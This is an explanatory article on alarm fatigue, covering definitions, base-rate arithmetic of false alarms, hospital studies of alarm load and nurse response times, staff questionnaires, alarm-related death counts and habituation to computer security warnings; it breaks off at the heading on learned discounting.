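# Alarm fatigue: why people stop responding to frequent warnings, and how to keep warnings heeded

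## What alarm fatigue is and what makes an alarm worth answering

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that required no action. Clinicians have used the term since at least the 1980s. The same problem affects process plants, control rooms, computer security teams and the agencies that warn the public of storms. It matters because people sometimes fail to respond to an alarm that does require action.

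In August 2010, a 60-year-old man was in an intensive care unit in Worcester, Massachusetts, with a head injury from a falling tree branch. His heart rate climbed, his blood oxygen fell, and his monitors sounded. According to *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, staff responded only after one hour, when a critical alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and his family withdrew life support several days later.

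The alert presents the death as an example of alarm fatigue, but the state inspectors' report left unclear how far alarm fatigue or a drug error contributed, according to the newspaper story the alert cites, The Boston Globe's *'Alarm fatigue' a factor in 2nd death* (2011). The patient had been restless and kept taking off the sensor that measured his blood oxygen, which set off an alarm for much of one day. On the day he stopped breathing, the alarms began at about 5 p.m. His nurse told investigators that he was fine when last seen, at about 5:15, and that later, while updating a record in another patient's room, the nurse thought someone else had responded. A nurse also gave him 5 milligrams of a sedative at once, when the resident had meant small doses up to that total.

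A day of pointless alarms from a loose sensor could well have made the staff less responsive. But even staff who aren't fatigued can assume a colleague is already on the way, and a monitor that sounded less often might not have prevented that.

### The terms

An alarm is a signal that a condition may need a timely response. People in security and software call it an alert. A false alarm sounds when the condition it reports is absent, as when an oxygen sensor has fallen off a patient who is breathing well. A non-actionable alarm calls for no response, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant.

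Under the international standard for medical alarms, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), an alarm condition is clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act within the time implied by the alarm's priority to prevent harm. A false alarm never qualifies, even if a nurse then has to refasten the sensor to prevent the next one. Neither does an accurate alarm about something the nurse already knows. A high-priority alarm for a problem that could have waited doesn't qualify either, although it may be worth keeping at a lower priority. Since the test relies on a panel's judgment, any count of actionable alarms depends partly on who sits on the panel.

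"False" is harder to apply to public warnings than to bedside alarms, because a monitor reports on the present, while a hurricane warning concerns something that has not happened yet. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur when a warning is issued. It also argues that a properly constructed warning is not falsified when the risk fails to materialize, just as a house that never burns does not show that the fire insurance was a mistake. Both positions are reasonable. If a skilled forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of flooding, there should be no flood seven times in ten. A resident who moved the furniture upstairs each time will still remember those seven warnings as false alarms, and that memory affects how the resident responds to the next one.

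"Alarm fatigue" is the hardest of these terms to define. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely or didn't define it. In their working definition, repeated alarms lead to sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness. The IEC standard also includes a cause in its definition, describing alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent signals desensitize the operator.

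Hardly anyone observes why an alarm goes unanswered. Kristensen, Edworthy and Özcan (2016) point out in *Alarm fatigue in the ward* that researchers infer fatigue from missed responses without considering what went on in the clinician's mind. If the evidence for fatigue is that nobody responded, fatigue cannot also be the reason nobody responded. The Joint Commission's alert comes close to this circular reasoning when it lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related deaths and injuries. It is safer to use "fatigue" to mean the poor response itself and to treat the cause as an open question in each case.

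Two possible causes of alarm fatigue are habituation and the cry-wolf effect. Habituation is the decline of an automatic response, such as turning toward a tone, when a stimulus is repeated without consequence. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in response to a warning caused by earlier false warnings. Kristensen and colleagues observe that the cry-wolf effect requires more of the listener, who has to hear the sound, understand it and then choose not to act. The alarm log looks the same whether a nurse no longer notices the tone or notices it and thinks "loose sensor again", but the two nurses probably need different remedies. A new sound might get the first nurse's attention, while the second has no reason to change until the alarm is right more often.

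*Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire* (2024) reports no clear association between the number of alarms in an intensive care unit and how fatigued its staff say they are.

### How often an alarm is true

The second nurse's guess, that this is probably another false one, may be quite correct, and a little arithmetic shows why.

In any period that a detector watches, such as an hour, a dangerous event either occurs or does not, and the alarm either sounds or does not. The four possible outcomes are a hit (event and alarm), a miss (event but no alarm), a false alarm (alarm but no event) and a correct silence (neither). Two rates describe how good the detector is. The hit rate is the share of events for which the alarm sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of uneventful hours in which it sounds. The base rate, which does not depend on the detector,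 is the share of all watched hours in which the event occurs.

What the person who hears the alarm wants to know is the predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Bayes' theorem gives it:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of events and sounds in 5 percent of uneventful hours, and suppose events occur in 1 hour of every 1,000. Over 100,000 hours the four outcomes come out like this:

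| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Event (100 hours) | 99 hits | 1 miss |
| No event (99,900 hours) | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct silences |

The alarm sounds in 5,094 hours, 99 of which contain an event, so its predictive value is about 2 percent. On a ward with 20 such monitors, staff would hear 24 false alarms a day and roughly one true alarm every two days.

This monitor works properly. It misses one event in a hundred, and only one silent hour in about 95,000 contains an event. When an alarm sounds, the chance of an event rises about twentyfold, from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. That chance is still small because events are so rare. The monitor sounds falsely in 5 percent of the 99,900 uneventful hours and correctly in 99 percent of the 100 eventful ones, which makes 4,995 false alarms and 99 true ones.

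A vendor who quotes a 5 percent false alarm rate and a nurse who complains that 98 percent of alarms are false may be describing the same machine, because the vendor divides false alarms by uneventful hours and the nurse divides them by all alarms. Readers need to know which denominator a specification uses to interpret its false alarm rate.

With the hit rate fixed at 99 percent, the predictive value moves with the other two figures as follows:

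| Base rate | False alarm rate 5% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

The detector stays the same down each column while the danger gets rarer. A monitor whose alarms are right two times in three on very sick patients is right about one time in fifty on healthier ones, so it makes sense to consider which patients a monitor watches before judging how well it works. The detector improves along each row. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate has to fall to about the base rate. If a danger occurs once in 1,000 hours, the detector can give a false alarm in no more than about one uneventful hour in 1,000.

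Raising the hit rate barely helps. If the monitor caught every event without exception, its predictive value would still round to 2 percent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its opening example, shown in the bottom row of the table, is a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

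Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Cutting the detection rate to 70 percent would lower that share only to 58 percent. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the security officer would face 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. At lower volumes one officer could, in principle, investigate every alarm, but Axelsson believed that a low share of true alarms would still teach the officer to ignore them all. That was a judgment, since Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but it distinguishes the number of alarms from the share worth having, which people often confuse.

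A false alarm rate means little unless we know whether it is counted per check, per hour or per warning. Many detectors test a reading every second, or 3,600 times an hour, so a monitor that errs on just one check in 70,000 will still sound falsely in about 5 percent of hours. Cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate would give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare.

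Designers often deliberately set an alarm's threshold, the level of evidence at which it sounds, very low so that it misses as little as possible, which causes more false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wasted check. A 2 percent chance that a patient has stopped breathing surely justifies a walk down the corridor, but it is less clear that anyone will keep making that walk 24 times a day.

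The invented monitor resembles real ones. The Joint Commission cites an estimate that 85 to 99 percent of hospital alarm signals need no clinical intervention. That range includes true alarms that need no action, whereas predictive value accounts only for false alarms. If the nurse already knew about the problem in half of the monitor's true alarms, the share of alarms worth answering would drop from 2 percent to 1 percent.

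### Where the idea came from

The cry-wolf effect is named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who lies about seeing a wolf so often that the villagers ignore him when one comes. The fable misleads by making the boy a liar. Even an honest and accurate lookout would wear out the villagers' patience if wolves were rare enough, because most of his alarms would be false.

Burglars may have known about alarm fatigue before psychologists did. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the security lore that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during a facility's normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

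*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) was the first book-length psychological treatment of the subject. It covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, protective behavior under time pressure, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why a false alarm happened. Mackie's note draws on Breznitz to describe effects that the arithmetic leaves out. Besides losing time, people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it and can count their preparations as wasted.

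In 1988 Robert Sorkin, a hearing researcher whose work is surveyed in Acoustics Today (2019), published a two-page paper titled "Why are people turning off our alarms?" He was writing for acousticians, in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, and "our" suggests that the alarms were theirs as well as his. People who switch off an alarm have usually formed an opinion of it.

As late as 1993, Bliss's *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* described the failure to respond to alarms as something researchers recognized but did not understand or quantify well. Bliss had 138 students work on a main task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly half of them when half were true. Most of the rest answered all or none. Bliss tested nothing below 25 percent, and the participants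 were students in a laboratory, not nurses. But if people respond in a similar way when only 2 percent of alarms are true, they will ignore nearly all the alarms from a monitor, even one that detects 99 percent of events.

The first job for someone who takes over a warning system is therefore to count the alarms, find out what share were worth answering, and time the responses. The next is to find out why people don't respond, because a loose sensor, a tone nobody notices, and confusion over whose job it is to respond need different fixes. Then someone has to decide whether each alarm is needed, and staff need a way to cope when one fault sets off hundreds at once. Thresholds come after that, since there is little point in adjusting an alarm that should be removed. Any change then needs a test of whether people respond better and whether anyone is safer, and hospitals have run many such tests.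 The same steps apply in security operations centers, where teams investigate alerts on an organization's computers, and to people who must approve an AI agent's actions one prompt after another. They are hardest to follow for warnings about the hazards of AI itself, where nobody knows the base rate.

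## Measuring alarm load and response in hospitals

A hospital that suspects alarm fatigue can measure how many alarms sound, what share of them needed action, how long staff took to respond, and how often alarm problems harmed patients. Published figures vary widely on all four, partly because hospitals differ and partly because researchers count different things. Comparing a ward with a published figure therefore requires knowing how the researchers measured it.

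### Alarms per bed per day

The usual measure of alarm load is the number of alarms per bed per day. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every bedside monitor alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages on a screen. The 381,560 that made a sound came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

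Including silent messages raises the load to about 1,250 per bed per day. Drew and colleagues thought these were worth collecting because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to respond. The choice of denominator has a smaller effect. The units had 77 beds, of which 66 were occupied on an average day. The figure of 187 is per occupied bed, and it would be 160 per installed bed.

An audit of another intensive care unit, *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023), found nearly 41 monitor alarms per occupied bed per hour, or about 980 a day. Estimated ventilator alarms brought the daily total to about 1,260, and the auditors had no data for other bedside equipment. This unit can be called five times as noisy as the ones in San Francisco only if both counts treat silent messages the same way. Alarm rates do vary between units, though, even within one hospital.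 *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that found an average of 350 alerts per bed per day overall and 771 in one intensive care unit.

Averages also hide how unevenly alarms are spread across patients. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate that hovered between 130 and 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. A count should therefore come with a list of the patients whose monitors produced the most alarms.

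The alarm load on a nurse depends on staffing as well as the number of alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. The two larger departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, and the rural one had a quarter as many, one every two minutes. But the rural department also had fewer nurses, so its load was 10 alarms per nurse per hour, against 17 or 18 in the others. Staff told the researchers that the beeping carried to neighboring teams, so these figures understate how many alarms each nurse hears.

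About 86 percent of the Swedish alarms were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, often because of a presumed sensor fault such as a loose electrode. A hospital that counted only alarms about vital signs would have missed most of the alarms.

### The share that needed action

The most careful way to judge which alarms were actionable is to record events and have clinicians review them later. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, mounting up to six small cameras in each patient's room. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. During 210 hours of recording, 5,070 alarms occurred.

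An alarm counted as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. The "should have led" condition lets reviewers include alarms that staff missed or misread. After a training period, research assistants made the first judgment and a physician checked every one. They needed another reviewer for only 54 of 4,674 alarms.

In intensive care, 76 percent of alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 12.9 percent were actionable. On the ward, 39 percent were accurate and 1.0 percent were actionable. The gap was widest for heart rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95 percent were accurate and 1 percent were actionable. A hospital that counted only false alarms would miss most of the heart rate alarms that required no action.

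In a study of alarm accuracy by Drew and colleagues, four nurse scientists compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded waveforms and found that 88.8 percent were false. That figure may not represent alarms in general, because it covers six types that made up about 3 percent of all audible alarms, and a single patient produced 45 percent of the alarms the nurses judged. The false share ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97 percent for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one.

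Even true alarms rarely signaled an episode that needed treatment. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

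Reviewing video or waveforms takes a great deal of labor, so other researchers have used cheaper tests. One is to ask the nurse, as in *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019). Another is to see whether a nurse comes. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal unit and defined a critical alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse entered within 90 seconds. A study of a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), used duration as a guide, on the reasoning that very short alarms rarely reflect a lasting deterioration. These tests give quite different results:

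| Source | Patients | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonafide and colleagues | Children in intensive care | Reviewers judged that the alarm led, or should have led, to action | 12.9% |
| Bonafide and colleagues | Children on a general ward | Same | 1.0% |
| *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* | Children on a general ward | The nurse thought the patient needed an intervention | 7% |
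| Joshi and colleagues | Newborns in intensive care | A nurse outside the room came within 90 seconds | 26% |
| *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* | Newborns in a hospital unit | The alarm lasted more than 30 seconds | 13% |

The 1 percent figure for children's wards is a share of all alarms about a patient's condition, while the 7 percent figure is a share of the nurse responses that researchers observed. The second figure therefore excludes alarms that no nurse noticed.

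Judging an alarm's relevance by whether a nurse comes is even less reliable in studies of alarm fatigue. If tired nurses stop coming, alarms will seem less relevant even though only the nurses' response has changed. Alarm duration doesn't depend on the staff's opinion and can be read from any monitor log. But a detached sensor can keep an alarm going for an hour, and a brief alarm can be true. In the Dutch unit, most nurses considered critical alarms relevant, yet the typical low-oxygen alarm that sounded while they were out of the room lasted 10 seconds.

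According to HealthDay's *Most ICU patient alarms not clinically accurate or relevant* (2018), a review led by Halley Ruppel found that the most rigorous of the 12 studies it covered judged alarms afterward, from recorded data and waveforms. This keeps a busy nurse's impressions out of the result, but it can also miss things the nurse knew, such as that a doctor had already ordered treatment.

Estimates of the share of hospital alarms that need action vary widely. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found studies that put it anywhere from under 1 percent to 26 percent in adult intensive care, and from 20 to 36 percent on adult wards. The studies' methods differed so much that the reviewers declined to calculate an average. The adult ward figures imply that 64 to 80 percent of alarms needed no action.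 That is below the 85 to 99 percent in The Joint Commission's 2013 alert, which came from a 2011 publication by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, so the alert's range may not apply to a particular hospital's wards.

### Response time

Researchers have to define a response before they can time it. In the 2015 video study, Bonafide and colleagues measured the time from when the alarm sounded until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. They timed only potentially critical alarms, and excluded the nearly half that sounded while a clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

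This method records a response only when the nurse reaches the room, so it misses a nurse who responds, in a sense, by checking a screen elsewhere and deciding that the patient is fine. Such remote checks are common. The Dutch nurses looked at their handheld devices first, and only 23 percent said they go straight to the room for a critical alarm.

Bonafide and colleagues then asked whether nurses were slower when a patient had recently produced many non-actionable alarms. They counted those alarms over the previous two hours and compared response times, in minutes:

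| Unit and non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Responses timed | Half came within | Three-quarters came within | Modeled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
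| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

Between the lowest and highest alarm loads, the modeled response time, which comes from a statistical curve fitted to the responses, tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The ward's median response time fell slightly, to 8.3 minutes, but its slow responses became much slower, and at the highest load the slowest quarter took almost an hour or more. A hospital that tracked only its median would have missed this, so it makes sense to report times for the slowest quarter or tenth as well.

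Bonafide's team published a larger video study in 2017, covering 100 children and 38 nurses over 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the main figures: 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. That sounds alarming until one separates out the alarms that mattered. Nurses answered the actionable ones in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

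The hospital's explanation is that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. If so, a long overall response time may reflect good judgment about which alarms could wait. But the reassuring result is based on at most 50 alarms, too few to show how often a nurse would leave a dangerous one unanswered. An average can also hide a single long delay.

The Swedish study used a third definition, the time until someone confirmed the alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms, such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Confirmation was slower when alarm load was higher, but only slightly for high-severity alarms, which took one extra second for every additional 128 alarms per hour. Low-severity alarms took an extra second for every additional 4.8 alarms per hour.

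On a normal day, technical alarms across the three departments rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. At the rates above, 250 more alarms an hour would be associated with responses about two seconds slower for high-severity alarms and 52 seconds slower for low-severity ones, so staff seem to have prioritized high-severity alarms.

However, Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true, and they did not measure how many alarms each nurse was exposed to. A low-severity alarm also stops sounding by itself if the patient's vital signs return to normal, so a late confirmation may just mean that nobody had cleared an old message.

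Response time alone is an incomplete measure, because a nurse who instantly silenced every alarm would get a perfect score. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured the quality of nurses' responses in intensive care. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Only 42 percent of responses met that standard. In the rest, nurses silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it, or deactivated it without looking for the cause.

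### Why slow responses may not be caused by alarms

Bonafide and colleagues said only that alarm fatigue could explain the 2015 results, which do not prove that useless alarms slow nurses down. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, and either could produce the same pattern.

Response times can rise with the number of alarms even when the alarms aren't what slows the nurse down. Suppose patients move more in the afternoon than in the morning, so their monitors sound more often. The nurse is also busy helping another patient that afternoon and takes longer to reach the room, but would have been just as slow with half as many alarms. The statistical test in the 2015 study accounted for differences between nurses, but this problem arises within a single nurse's shift.

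Joshi and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly to infants with chronic illnesses and faster to unstable ones. In the 2017 study, nurses were slower when family members were at the bedside. A parent who picks up a child may well disturb a sensor, and a nurse who knows the parent is there has less reason to hurry. A ward with many visitors could therefore have both more false alarms and slower responses without either causing the other.

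Slow responses can also cause high alarm counts. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone refastens it. If a nurse is busy elsewhere for two hours, the patient accumulates dozens of non-actionable alarms, and the nurse will probably be slow to answer the next one too. This could have affected the 2015 study, because it counted earlier alarms from the same patient.

Only two of the 24 observational studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed tested whether alarm load and response time were related. One was the 2015 video study. The other, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. But it found no association between response time and exposure to false alarms, which does not fit well with the cry-wolf explanation of alarm fatigue.

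The 2017 study had enough data to examine several influences on response time. Nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, had less than a year of experience, or had previously responded to an alarm from the same patient. They slowed a little with each hour of the shift. A hospital that wants to isolate the effect of alarms should at least record staffing, time of day, and whether anyone was with the patient. A better test could be to reduce alarms for some randomly chosen patients, leave staffing unchanged, and see whether nurses respond faster to the alarms that remain.

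### What questionnaires capture

Response times are laborious to collect, so many researchers ask staff how fatigued they are. The Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire has nine statements that staff rate from 0 to 4. For *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) gave it to nurses at a Munich university hospital. The 59 who answered every item scored 17.7 out of 36 on average, which the researchers called moderate to high.

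Five of the statements concern how alarms affect the respondent, such as by reducing concentration, interrupting work, or causing headaches. The other four concern the ward: whether staff receive updated instructions on alarms, whether those responsible respond quickly and appropriately, whether the signals make clear which patient needs help, and whether staff adjust alarm limits to the patient. Lack of instructions contributed more to the average score than any other item. A ward that stopped circulating its alarm instructions could therefore get a higher fatigue score even if nobody's behavior had changed.

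People's answers to the four ward items also aren't very consistent with one another. Researchers often check this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises toward 1 as consistency increases, and the usual minimum is 0.70. The five personal items scored 0.78, but the ward items scored only 0.53, and earlier tests of the questionnaire gave similarly low figures.

Nurses with higher scores tended to rate themselves as more fatigued on a separate scale from 0 to 100 percent, with a correlation of 0.52, which shows that the questionnaire measures something nurses recognize as alarm fatigue. The correlation doesn't show that these nurses miss alarms, because none of the nine statements is about having ignored one and the researchers did not measure errors. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody could compare a nurse's score with that nurse's responses to alarms. Participation was voluntary,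 so the survey may have attracted the people most bothered by alarms.

Joshi and colleagues used a questionnaire and video recordings in the same unit. The nurses did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle. On video, when they were outside the room, they reached it within 90 seconds for 26 percent of critical alarms. A manager with only the questionnaire would have seen no overload, while one with only the video might have seen severe fatigue. Neither method showed whether the infants needed a nurse during the other 74 percent of these alarms.

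Questionnaires are better suited to measuring how alarms affect staff than how often staff miss them. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies in which nurses linked alarms to headaches, exhaustion, anxiety, and frustration at not finishing essential work. These effects are good reasons to reduce alarms even if no patient is harmed. The evidence on missed alarms is weaker because it consists largely of nurses' reports of their own behavior. In one source cited in the review, 93 percent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms, but we can't tell from this how often it happened or whether the alarms mattered.

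### Counting deaths and injuries

Hospitals most want to prevent harm, but it is also the hardest outcome to count. The best-known American figures come from Sentinel Event Alert 50, which The Joint Commission published in April 2013. The Commission's database of sentinel events, which are serious incidents involving patients, contained 98 alarm-related reports from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed additional care or a longer stay.

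The alert gives counts for four major contributing factors:

| Contributing factor | Events |
|---|---|
| Alarm signals inappropriately turned off | 36 |
| Absent or inadequate alarm system | 30 |
| Alarm signals not audible in all areas | 25 |
| Improper alarm settings | 21 |

The counts add up to more than 98 because an event can have several causes. Alarm fatigue isn't in the table because the alert lists it as the most common factor but gives no count for it. Some of the 36 events in which staff turned off an alarm may have begun with fatigue, since people tend to turn off alarms that bother them. But staff could not have grown tired of an alarm that was absent or inaudible, so citing the 80 deaths as deaths from alarm fatigue would be wrong.

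Reports of alarm-related deaths do not show how common such deaths are. Hospitals mostly report these events voluntarily, and The Joint Commission warns that the reports represent a small proportion of the actual total and cannot be used to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. A rise in reports could mean that more patients were harmed or that more hospitals reported.

The alert also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. It dates them from January 2005 to June 2010, but the correct period is probably 2005 through 2008. The FDA's notice of January 2011, reproduced in HCPLive's *Growing alarm over alarm fatigue in hospitals*, gives those years, as does CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. The alert's press release, The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm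 Safety in Hospitals* (2013), refers to "a recent four-year period", which also fits.

The longer period seems to belong to a different count. MD+DI (2012), a trade magazine for the device industry, reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical technology, found that manufacturers had filed 216 reports of deaths related to monitor alarms between January 2005 and June 2010. Whoever wrote the alert may have attached ECRI's dates to the FDA's number. The choice of period changes the annual rate, since 566 deaths come to about 140 a year over four years but about 100 a year over five and a half.

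The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, later placed The Joint Commission's 80 deaths in 2005 to 2008 as well, although all of them come from reports dated 2009 or later. Like The Joint Commission's figure, the FDA's doesn't measure fatigue alone. In its notice, the agency blamed alarms that users could easily disable and staff who didn't know how the equipment worked.

Most hospitals will have too few alarm-related deaths to tell from the count whether safety is improving. They can learn more by reviewing every cardiac or respiratory arrest to see whether an alarm sounded beforehand and how long staff took to respond. In the five San Francisco units, 17 patients had such an arrest in one month, enough to find problems even if most of the arrests had nothing to do with alarms.

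The review should also check whether the alarms were on. PSNet, a patient safety site run by the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a man recovering from a heart attack whose heart monitor alarms had all been silenced. Nobody checked on him for about four hours, and the nurse who came to take his morning vital signs found him dead. The doctors thought he had probably suffered a fatal heart rhythm, which an active alarm would likely have caught. A log of response times would show no delay in a case like this, so hospitals also need to record when alarms are off and for how long.

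## Finding out why people stop responding

People may stop responding to an alarm because they no longer notice it (habituation), have learned that it is usually wrong (learned discounting), have no time (overload), or dismiss it without thinking (habit).

Field data rarely show which of the four explanations applies. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and several linked frequent, unspecific alerts to a weaker response. But staff who receive many such alerts see the same signal repeatedly, find most of the alerts false, and have less time for each one, so all four explanations predict a weaker response. To tell them apart, researchers need studies that vary one factor at a time.

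### Habituation

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. A person who first sees a warning forms a mental model of it. When a warning appears again, the brain compares it with the model, and if the two match, the response weakens. Because this happens automatically, asking people whether they still pay attention may not detect it. The theory predicts two changes that can help diagnose habituation. Attention should partly recover after a break, because the model fades, and it should recover when the warning looks different, because the model no longer fits.

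Brain scans show the decline directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second showing and kept falling.

Tiredness would produce a similar decline in brain activity. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each, mixed with 20 screens that appeared only once. Activity fell steadily over the six showings. But in almost every region with this decline, the screens that appeared once drew a stronger response than the final showing of the repeated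 images. Tiredness would have weakened the response to both. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but repetition reduced both responses by a similar amount, so a more frightening warning may lose its effect just as fast.

Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over five days, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. On the first day, participants' eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times (each time is called a fixation), and by the fifth day that had fallen to 7.4. Participants saw each warning four times a day, and each repeat lowered the count by about a quarter of a fixation, or about three-quarters over the day. After a night without warnings, the count rose by a little over a third of a fixation, about half of what it had lost during the day.

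None of this shows that people act differently, so the team also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and confirmed with a quiz that they knew all four. The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings per weekday, and just over a third of these warnings included a risky permission.

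The 55 students who always saw the same warning rejected 87 percent of risky apps at first and 55 percent by the end. The other 47 saw a warning that kept changing its appearance, sometimes with an animation, and their rejection rate fell only from 87 percent to 76 percent.

Both groups started at 87 percent, so the changing warnings weren't more eye-catching at the outset. Both also faced the same kinds of permissions, which makes appearance the likely reason for the 21-point gap at the end. That gap is about two-thirds of the 32-point fall among students who saw the fixed warning. The remaining third could be habituation that the new designs didn't prevent, or students may have learned that the warnings meant little, since the researchers had made sure the apps were safe and ignoring a warning did no harm.

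If habituation is the cause, the remedy is to vary the warning's appearance or show it less often. The experiment supports variation for three weeks, with a new set of four designs every four days, but it doesn't show whether the benefit would last a year. Hospitals have less freedom than app stores to vary their warnings, because nurses have to recognize what each tone means.

### Learned discounting

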